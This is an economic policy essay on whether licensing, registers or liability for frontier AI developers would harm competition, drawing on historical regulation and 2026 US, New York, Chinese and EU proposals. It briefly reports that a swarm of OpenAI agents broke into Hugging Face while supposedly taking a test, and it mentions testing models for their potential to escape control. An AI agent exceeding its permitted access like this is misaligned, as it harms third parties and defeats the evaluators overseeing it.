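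Others give regulation a larger role. The American Banker opinion article *What dearth of new banks means for the industry's future* cites a Richmond Fed study as evidence that regulatory policy played a significant part. A banker interviewed by the Richmond Fed said younger colleagues were frustrated with both regulation and the economy. Later events weaken the explanation based on interest rates alone, though they don't settle the matter. The FDIC returned to a three-year period of closer supervision in 2016, and interest rates passed 5 percent in 2023, yet the number of new banks remained far below 100 a year.

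An AI license introduced while investors are avoiding the industry will appear to stop nobody, because nobody is applying, and may start keeping firms out only when investors return. Evaluators who blame the license alone for the lack of new firms will overstate its effect.

### Data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how compliance costs can affect competition even when firms do not need a license. Companies that process personal data must follow detailed rules and risk large fines if they break them.

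Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect, for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU, and they were more likely to keep the largest ones. Concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mostly among those that handle personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

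One plausible reason is that a website worried about a fine will keep a supplier with a large legal department and drop one it has never heard of. Customers of licensed AI developers could do the same, even if every developer met the same standard.

Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes, including the often-quoted 17 percent, had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Anyone measuring the effect of an AI rule a few weeks after its introduction would risk mistaking a panic for a lasting change.

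In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the app market, the GDPR reduces both total app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

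The fall in new launches matters more than the loss of existing apps, most of which may have had little value, since app stores are full of abandoned games and flashlight apps. If nobody can tell beforehand which apps will become popular, halving the number of launches also eliminates about half of the future hits.

The research design can't easily support such large numbers, though. In a published response, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that the study lacked a key variable and had no control group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. They thought it had probably overestimated the exits and that other changes might explain them better. In August 2018, for instance, Google began requiring new Play Store apps to support a recent version of Android, which would discourage launches regardless of the GDPR. The drop that Johnson and colleagues found within a single week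 is easier to attribute to the GDPR than a decline over several quarters.

The regulation did achieve part of its purpose. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a digest of the app study, reports that apps became less intrusive. Whether that was worth the lost apps depends on how much people value privacy, though the study's title emphasizes the loss.

### Meat inspection

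The studies of these four cases mostly measure what a rule did after it took effect. The history of American meat inspection also shows how established firms helped write the rules.

By the 1880s three Chicago companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, dominated the trade in refrigerated beef, and critics called them the Beef Trust. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, recounts that the packers agreed in May 1891 to control shipments, but a new firm, Cudahy, undercut them. They brought Cudahy into a second agreement two years later, but members cheated, another newcomer refused to join, and by May 1896 that cartel had also collapsed. Open entry did more to defeat the cartels than the new Sherman Antitrust Act did.

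Meanwhile several European countries had banned American pork, saying it carried disease. The packers came to see federal inspection as a way to reopen those markets, and in 1891 Congress provided it at taxpayers' expense. Inspection was voluntary for meat sold between states, so it worked as a certification. Newman reports that the government's stamp was worth an extra eighth to a quarter of a cent on each product, and that most inspectors went to the larger plants.

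The law had supporters besides the big packers. Libecap (1992) found in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* that it partly reflected fear of the packers' power among small businesses and farmers, including local slaughterhouses that were losing customers to cheap refrigerated beef.

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge wrote a bill that would have made inspection compulsory and charged the packers for it. Thomas Wilson, speaking for the packers, told a House committee that they had "no objection" to more inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them." He also complained that smaller, uninspected firms had an advantage because nobody condemned their diseased animals. Congress made inspection compulsory for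 meat crossing state lines and had taxpayers pay for it.

A plant without an inspector could no longer sell across state lines, so the certification had become a license. Inspection was free, but small firms still went without it because the Department of Agriculture had a limited budget and could decide that a plant was too small to justify an inspector. Small firms that did get an inspector often had to rebuild or buy separate machinery, while the Chicago plants needed few changes. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Over the same years, Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to more than 9 percent.

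The figures for the fall from 923 to 300 come from a trade magazine of the time, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. A packer that went back to selling only within its own state counts as lost even if it stayed in business. *The Jungle* had also damaged sales. Newman, a fellow of the Mises Institute, which opposes most regulation, calls the law cronyism but concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat.

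Newman also rejects the simpler story that the packers designed the law as a cartel. In his account, they faced a hostile bill and turned it to their advantage. Critics of AI regulation now draw on this history, and one newsletter, Malone News (2026), describes something very similar happening in AI. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the packers' part in amending the law doesn't show that inspection was unnecessary. It does suggest that drafters should watch late amendments about who pays and who must comply.

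The Chicago packers' advantage eventually faded even though the law remained. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, then fell to 58 percent by 1929. Refrigerated trucks let rivals slaughter animals closer to the farm, and grocery chains began buying directly from small packers.

### Where the harm was largest, and how much carries over to AI

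Competition suffered most where officials could keep out a qualified firm and were under no pressure to decide quickly. The Civil Aeronautics Board could decide that the country had enough airlines, and the Department of Agriculture could leave a small meatpacker without an inspector. In both industries, existing firms lost nothing while an applicant waited. Tighter bank rules did limited damage in a slump because few people wanted to start banks then.

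Licensing did less harm where customers could buy from firms outside the scheme. For much of the Civil Aeronautics Board's existence, passengers flying within California could choose airlines that did not need its approval. Open-weight models and foreign services could give AI customers a similar alternative, unless the license covers them too or the government blocks their use.

None of this evidence shows that licensing helps firms collude. Showing that would require a different kind of study. The best-known study of that kind is from Denmark, where concrete prices rose after the government began publishing them.

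| Case | What kept firms out | Closest parallel in AI | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Cost and delay: required training | A license that also covers small developers | Entry costs a worker a year or so, not billions of dollars |
| Airlines | Refusal and delay: the Board saw no need for more airlines | An agency that may reject a developer as unnecessary | Large airlines had no clear cost advantage; the Board also set fares |
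| Banks | Cost, and possibly delay: capital rules and years of closer supervision | A license that a company needs before it has any income | Bank founders need modest, early profits; AI investors accept years of losses |
| Data protection | Cost: compliance and the fear of fines | Duties that reach companies building products on AI models | Affects many small firms, and nobody has to approve them |
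| Meat inspection | Cost and refusal: rebuilt plants and too few inspectors | A shortage of qualified testers | An inspector can see a dirty floor more easily than a dangerous ability |

Because AI training budgets are so large, the cost of compliance matters less and delay matters more. Suppose a newcomer has spent $2 billion developing a model and pays 10 percent a year for its capital. A $5 million application adds 0.25 percent to its costs. If approval takes six months, the delay costs another $100 million in capital, and rivals may have released something better by then. For a company spending $20 million on a specialized model, the same application would add 25 percent.

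## Whether the leading AI companies gain from being licensed

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has accused particular companies of the behavior Stigler's theory describes. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. By September 2026 he was also accusing OpenAI and had begun using the word "cartel".

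### The accusation

Sacks was answering *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while supposedly taking a test. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to bring in China. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators and asked governments to require its rivals to do the same. Amodei also sought an antitrust waiver, which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes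 as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on pace.

Sacks replied on September 13 in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. He told Amodei and Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their companies held a "duopoly" at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said they should stop pretending that Congress had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or that they needed an approval process that overrode product liability. He added that they did not need evaluators to police competitors who were behind them.

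His other phrase, "DMV for AI", refers to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. In July, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, he called a self-regulatory organization "infinitely better" than a new agency, which he thought would soon become such a DMV. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then proposed a body modeled on FINRA. By August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks had decided that the "self" in self-regulatory was a pretense, because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He predicted long queues, a Chinese victory and "pure regulatory capture".

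The leading companies have the most models waiting to be released, so they have little obvious reason to want a licensing queue. It would help them only if the delay hurt their challengers more, as it would if the challengers had no older models to sell. Sacks's prediction that licensing would slow America down is therefore compatible with his charge that the leading companies would profit from it, but it isn't evidence for that charge.

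Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts more weight on cost. Audits are fixed costs, which burden startups most, whereas liability grows with what a product does. Amodei's essay proposed audits without mentioning liability. Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that a company of Facebook's size "just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

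The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that the leading companies could also gain by slowing down together, because each could then spend less without fear that another would overtake it. Training frontier models is so expensive that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 even as its revenue set a record. The companies would benefit even if no rival left the market, so this is closer to a true cartel than the fixed-cost explanation is.

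### What the companies answer

The usual reply is that the rules would not affect small companies. In August, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. OpenAI said in September that frontier safety requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also spoke of a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hassabis would exempt startups and academics.

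The framework that Anthropic published in June would exempt small developers, such as a three-person startup. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The cost of evaluation weighs more on a company about to become the next serious rival than on the leaders. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year. In August Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so the contract costs it about 0.3 percent of revenue. The same contract would cost a company just over the $500 million revenue line 40 percent of its revenue. Such a company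 would surely buy a smaller contract, but even one at a tenth of the price would take 4 percent, more than ten times Anthropic's share. The FRONTIER Act would be easier on these challengers because, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, its heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed organization, would begin only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

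Exempting small firms doesn't rebut the charge that licensing creates a cartel, because a cartel needs only the firms large enough to affect prices. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high. As The American Conservative points out, he limited the plan to firms with at least 50 employees.

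The companies can also say that licensing would hurt them, citing what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department put Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight and got them back about two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, called this a license in all but name and complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get one.

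The closest thing to licensing that American AI developers have experienced hurt only the two leaders. But it was improvised, and a company that has been through it might reasonably prefer a formal license with published criteria. It would then be asking for regulation out of self-interest, without trying to exclude anyone.

The effect of liability is harder to judge. Sacks believes that both companies face enormous product-liability exposure if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. A license would add to their costs if it left that exposure unchanged, but if it protected them in court, it could be worth more to them than excluding any number of rivals. None of the five elements of Amodei's June proposal provides such protection, though a jury might still count an approval in a company's favor.

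Kahn's defense of regulation is that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many rules. This is a good counterexample to the view that all regulation ends in monopoly. It is of little use for judging frontier AI, where losing one company out of five would matter far more than losing a hundred restaurants.

### What they lobbied for and against

If the leading AI companies wanted regulation to shield them from competitors, we would expect them to have supported it when legislators offered it. Some did in 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for licensing and Brad Smith of Microsoft compared it to proving that one can drive (quoted in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*). The companies were less supportive of actual bills.

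A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026). Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, a Croatian news report from tportal, oversimplifies by saying that Anthropic opposed the bill too.

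In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, a less demanding bill that required companies to publish their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support it before it passed. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it".

New York's RAISE Act imposed similar duties. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass it, along with SB 53 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. OpenAI now lists all three among the state efforts it supports. However, Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund a super PAC, a political committee with no limit on its spending, that wants federal law to override state AI rules. Brockman's donations aren't company policy, but legislators in Albany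 and Sacramento have good reason to take them into account.

OpenAI first said that many provisions of the federal proposal from Obernolte and Trahan, which became the FRONTIER Act, were "worthy of support". In September it endorsed the independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The same month it called for binding federal rules and backed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal and noted that it came after the Hugging Face break-in.

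The two companies have moved in opposite directions on licensing. Anthropic spent 2025 asking for transparency laws. In his June essay, Amodei said these were no longer enough and proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for its potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape control, or to automate AI research that would worsen those dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release, so each model would in effect need a license. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for legal speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely.

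OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 but no longer wants it. Its June plan calls for mandatory government evaluations of the most capable models, but says that the evaluators' job is "not to approve or block deployments" (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

None of this looks like a joint campaign for a protective license. OpenAI resisted state rules until the politics changed, and it still prefers rules that can't stop a release. Anthropic's record is more consistent, but it fits two motives equally well. A company that believed its own warnings would want every rival bound by the same rules, because slowing down alone means losing ground, and a company that wanted to burden its rivals would want the same thing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei wants the government to mandate what Anthropic already does.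 Such a mandate would be close to Salop and Scheffman's example of a mandatory product standard.

### What experts feared in 2024

The most careful research on this question is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each about how industry might capture American AI policy. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them European. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

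They defined capture more broadly than Stigler did, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. A weak law could therefore count as capture, and most interviewees feared weak laws. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought that AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not succeeded commercially. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry didn't matter when a training run cost a billion dollars.

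Interviewees talked far more about how companies shape what policymakers think. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. One interviewee said companies steer discussion into technical details, where they know more than anyone in government. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

Seventeen interviews, some with people found through personal referrals, can't establish how common a motive is, and outsiders may not know what a company wants. Some of the interviewees' reasoning is also out of date. The argument that AI companies had no commercial position to protect made sense in early 2024, but no longer does now that Anthropic's revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars. No interviewee thought that companies were then trying to achieve regulatory capture by influencing how the regulator was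 designed. Since then, Hassabis has proposed a standards body funded by the labs, and Altman and the heads of Microsoft and xAI have welcomed the idea.

Events so far support the fear of weak rules more than the fear of barriers to entry. The September accord between Trump and the AI companies is voluntary, and the sharpest lobbying fights have been over whether state laws survive. Anyone drafting a license should expect companies to press for exemptions and soft deadlines at least as hard as for barriers to entry.

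### The market a license would freeze

Frontier AI was becoming concentrated without any licensing requirement. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that large technology companies already control several things a newcomer needs: computing power, data, access to existing models, and sales channels. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the infrastructure their smaller rivals depend on. Corrigan worried that a few companies building nearly identical systems would have the same blind spots.

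He counted six leading developers of large models. Sixteen months later, Sacks counted two at the frontier. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, agrees with Sacks and doubts that the others can catch up. But the Townhall article that reprinted Sacks's post calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. Both can be right, because hundreds of companies sell products built on AI models while very few train the best ones. A license required only of frontier developers would apply to the part of the industry that is already concentrated.

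The ranking of the leading AI companies is still changing, though. Anthropic's revenue in August was running at more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, and by September Karpf judged that it was beating OpenAI. A license that protected the leaders of 2025 might have prevented that. The number of firms that could still overtake the leaders is therefore a better measure of how much a license would harm competition than today's market concentration.

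Open-weight models are the strongest check on the leading AI companies, and they are close behind. Meta's trailed the best closed models by about four months in September 2026, according to the Townhall article against regulatory capture, which predicts that the gap will close on its own unless Washington keeps it open. The article is an opinion piece against regulation, so it may understate the gap. The American Conservative also counts Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek as a competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

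Such a short lag could reduce what the leaders would gain from licensing. Suppose that a licensing body takes six months to approve each new model, and that an open developer outside the scheme stays four months behind the leader and keeps publishing its weights. Customers could then download a model as capable as the leader's two months before the leader was allowed to release its own. If the license also covered open-weight models and the government could enforce it, the leader would release later but keep its head start.

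This arithmetic assumes that the open developers don't depend on the leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying Claude, its main model. To the extent that open developers learn from the leaders' released models, delaying those releases also delays the copies.

OpenAI says that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost and control. Amodei wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Hassabis would test any model at the frontier, open or closed, from any country. How much these positions differ in practice depends on whether the threshold moves. If it stays at the level of today's best closed models, open models that trail by only a few months will soon cross it, even if nobody meant the rules to cover them.

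Excluding them would also harm safety. After the July break-in, Hugging Face needed help decoding the attack. The American Conservative reports that Claude's safeguards against misuse kept it from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model.

### Why motive doesn't settle the effect

People with opposite motives have asked for licensing. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* demanded a public licensing system for frontier AI, along with liability and money set aside for damage. It also called for barring Anthropic and OpenAI from selling shares until Congress created the licensing system. The article treats the companies' voluntary commitments as close to worthless. A license that Congress passed for those reasons would keep out the same challengers as an identical license drafted by Anthropic.

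The accusers also have interests. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in AI startups, although he says that he and the firm have sold most of their AI holdings. Meta, which publishes open models, would gain if arguments about capture kept those models unregulated. Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies sometimes accuse others of capture because it serves their own interests. A bad motive on the part of either Sacks or Amodei would not settle whether Sacks's accusation is true.

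Knowing a company's motive still helps a drafter decide which provisions to check. A company that wants protection will care whether its own test procedures become the standard, whether a license shields it from lawsuits, and whether open-weight models need one too. But whether it gains depends on the terms, not on who wrote them. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain from a law that had all three provisions and applied to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They would probably lose from one that applied only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, left open models and lawsuits alone, and accepted any adequate method of testing.

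## Choosing between a register, a license and liability

The first design choice is whether an authority should be able to keep a developer out of the market at all. A licensing body can do this, but the keeper of a register can't, at least on paper. Under liability law, no official deals with a developer until somebody sues. But the weaker instruments can become stronger ones, often through a clause about forms or penalties that few legislators would notice.

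### The proposals for a register

Two months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments start with a registry, which is milder than a license. Developers of the largest models would confidentially tell a government office each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model itself. The government would then know who was building what, which in 2023 it knew only from what companies chose to publish.

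For a newcomer, that means some paperwork. The enforcement rules are much harsher. A developer that made an "inadequate or deceptive" disclosure would face de-registration at the least, and it would be illegal for anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model. If an official found a startup's account of its training data inadequate and de-registered its model, every customer would have to stop using it, so registration would in effect work as a license. Hadfield and colleagues also called registration a foundational step toward licensing, if policymakers saw a need for it.

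A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, proposed a fuller version that explicitly excluded licensing and mandatory standards. Developers would mostly report information they already had and check it twice a year. The fine for not registering would be a percentage of turnover, which is fairer to small firms than a flat sum. But the proposal kept the rule that third parties may use only registered models, and made it the main means of enforcement.

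That rule does little harm if the registrar must accept every complete filing, because it then affects only developers who refuse to file. The risk is that officials can dispute whether a filing is complete. McKernon and colleagues list eleven kinds of information. Some are facts, such as the number of parameters, but others are descriptions, such as how the developer protects the model from theft, and an official can always ask for a longer description.

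Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, again including Cuéllar, were more skeptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They noted that a registrar often can't tell whether a filing is true without an audit, and that regulators may not enforce even simple duties. For example, American sponsors of clinical trials must report their results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials had broken the rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone even though the law allows penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues also feared that a broad register would overwhelm its staff with filings and burden the academic and open-source researchers who provide much of what the public knows about these models.

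These objections apply mostly to broad registers. Nobody will overlook a missing filing when only a dozen frontier developers must file. But the warning about labels applies to a register of any size. For example, pesticide makers must "register" their products with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which weighs costs and benefits before it approves them, so this registration is a license.

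They did see uses for a register. There is some evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. A register also gives officials a common name for each model, so if several people report a dangerous failure, officials can tell whether the reports concern the same one.

### Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act

The register in the FRONTIER Act requires much less than either proposal. Under section 4(k) of the bill text dated July 22, 2026, on Rep. Trahan's website, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The duty would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A newcomer could therefore start its first big training run before filing anything.

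The statement lists the company's name and any other names it uses, the addresses of its headquarters and American offices, its main owners, and three people to contact. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would publish a list of the developers that had filed, without the contact details. A company that operated without a current statement, lied in it or failed to pay on time would owe $10,000 a day.

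The section gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse entry by rejecting a statement. The statement covers only names, addresses and owners, so a developer cannot fail for being unsafe. Under another part of the bill, any official, including the President, who wants to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk must use the bill's emergency orders, which require written reasons and expire unless renewed. A developer could sue over any other kind of order issued on that ground.

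Still, an unfriendly official would have some room to cause trouble:

- **The form.** Developers must file in the "form and manner" that the Under Secretary prescribes, but the section sets no deadline for prescribing it. If the year ran out before the form existed, nobody could be sure of filing validly.
- **Renewal.** A developer must renew every year, and also by the date of any material change to what it reported. A private company has to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, along with former owners of that size from the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. A startup that raises money from new investors could therefore fall out of compliance on the day the deal closes, while a listed rival could go years without a change to report.
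- **The fee.** Fees must cover the cost of running the register, but the section has no rule for dividing that cost among developers.

None of this amounts to a license. If the Under Secretary treated a filing as defective, the Attorney General or a participating state would have to sue to collect the penalty, and a judge would decide the case.

The size of the penalty is unclear. At $10,000 a day, the specific penalty comes to $3.65 million a year, which Anthropic, at its August rate, took in about every half hour. But section 4 also has a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, with court injunctions, for breaking any part of the section, including 4(k). A court might or might not decide that the specific penalty displaces the general one. For a company just over the threshold, the specific penalty would be a nuisance, but the general one could be as much as $365 million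 a year.

A drafter could fix most of these problems in a few sentences. The filing would take effect when the office receives it. Officials could ask for missing items, and the developer could keep working while it supplied them. Developers would get 30 days' grace after a change of ownership, and only one penalty would apply. The register would still serve Congress's purpose, but it would be difficult to use it to keep developers out.

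### New York's version

New York already has such a duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The filing section, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), is so similar to 4(k) that the federal drafters seem to have borrowed from it. Both have the same ban on developing, deploying or operating without a statement, require the same information about ownership and contacts, and create the same kind of public list.

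New York gives its officials more discretion, however. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the law doesn't fix the list of questions. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) also says the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. Developers share the cost of administering the whole law, whereas the federal fee would pay only for the register. Over several years, the office could use these powers to turn a page of contact details into a long questionnaire on safety. It would decide what a complete answer had to include, though it still couldn't refuse one.

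Two things limit the danger. The duty to file applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so it can't stop a company that is just starting. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and the office can impose it only after notice and a hearing. A firm with just over $500 million in revenue that never filed would pay $365,000 a year, or 0.07 percent of its revenue, before any other penalties.

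New York opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the registration deadline as January 1, 2027. It is still unclear how strictly the state will enforce the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how.

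### China's filing system

In China, the office that receives the filings also judges their contents. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing system, which covers generative-AI services that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024, now a national standard, specifies what companies must test in the required security assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, many of which concern politics.

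The release of Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot is good evidence that the filing works as an approval. Baidu presented the chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, when the regulator cleared a first group of services. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models themselves. An employee of one AI company said the company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers what to change, and passed on a second attempt after months.

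By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them in that year. The regulator names the services that pass but doesn't publish how many failed, gave up or never applied, so the figures can't show how much entry the system prevents. They do show that requiring approval in advance doesn't always leave a market with only three firms. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the prices of some models by as much as 97 percent and Baidu made two of its models free, which is evidence that they weren't acting as a cartel.

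The system also subtly affects who builds models. A product built on a model that has already passed can go through a lighter local registration, as 105 products did in 2024. This sensibly avoids testing the same model twice, but it also lets a newcomer reach the market more easily as a customer of an approved firm than as its competitor.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | New York RAISE Act | China |
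|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | Names, offices, owners, contacts | The same, plus whatever the office requires | Safety assessment and test materials |
| Can officials add questions? | The section lists only these four items | Yes | Yes |
| Before launch, the developer must | File and pay | File and pay | Pass the assessment |
| Penalty for skipping it | $10,000 a day, possibly more | $1,000 a day after a hearing, and possibly other penalties | Officials can suspend the service |

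### What a license adds, and what it costs

One clear advantage of a license over a register is that officials can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, and the developer has to show that the model is safe. Under a register with emergency orders, officials have to find the danger and act on it. If they are slow or short of staff, a registered developer can carry on in the meantime, whereas a license applicant has to wait.

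Waiting is therefore the main cost to an entrant. Guha and colleagues give a median review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018, down from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. A review of 10.1 months would cost the newcomer described earlier, which had spent $2 billion at a capital cost of 10 percent a year, about $168 million before it sold anything. A drug company can recover from a slow review because drug patents last for years, but an AI model may be out of date by the time its review ends.

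The New York department that now runs the AI register has tried licensing too. In June 2015 it began to require a license, known as the BitLicense, for companies that deal in cryptocurrency. By the end of January 2017 it had issued three. The exchange Kraken stopped serving New York customers rather than apply. Companies already operating when the rule took effect could continue if they applied within 45 days, unless the department turned them down. A company founded a few months later had to wait for approval before it could operate. The department had good reasons to be careful, because theft and fraud were common in the industry, but the wait was much harder on new firms than on established ones.

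A license can also become a moratorium if the agency stops deciding applications, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airline routes. Criteria, deadlines and appeals can prevent some of this. A drafter should weigh these drawbacks against the license's advantage over a register with a stop order, which is that it would catch a model whose danger shows up in tests before release and which does its damage too quickly for an order to help. If officials have no test that reliably finds such models, the license does little more than delay releases.

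### How Europe replaced licenses with notices

Governments seldom give up a licensing power, but the European Union made its members do it in telecommunications. During the 1990s countries could require phone companies to hold individual licenses, and the conditions varied widely between countries. The Authorisation Directive of 2002, which applied from July 2003, replaced most of these licenses with a "general authorization", under which the same industry rules apply to everyone and any company that follows them may operate. A country can ask a company to notify the regulator, but it can't make the company wait for a decision before it starts operating.

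The directive also limits the notice to the company's identity, a contact, a short description of the planned service, and an approximate start date. Fees may cover only administrative costs. If a company needs proof of its status, for instance to negotiate with another network, the regulator must issue a standard declaration within a week. Regulators can still stop a company from operating if it commits serious and repeated breaches. The EU carried the system over into its current telecoms code in 2018.

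The effect of this one change on competition is hard to separate from that of the EU forcing the old monopolies to open their networks in the same years. Its drafting is still the best model available for an AI register, because it shows that a regulator can have detailed rules, a list of firms and the power to shut a firm down without deciding which firms may enter the market.

The EU still requires companies that want their own radio frequencies to get individual permission, because their signals could interfere with each other. It kept the license where letting everyone in would cause harm and dropped it for the rest of the business. An AI law could likewise require approval only for a specific dangerous activity, such as selling a model with its biological safeguards removed, and ask for a notice in all other cases.

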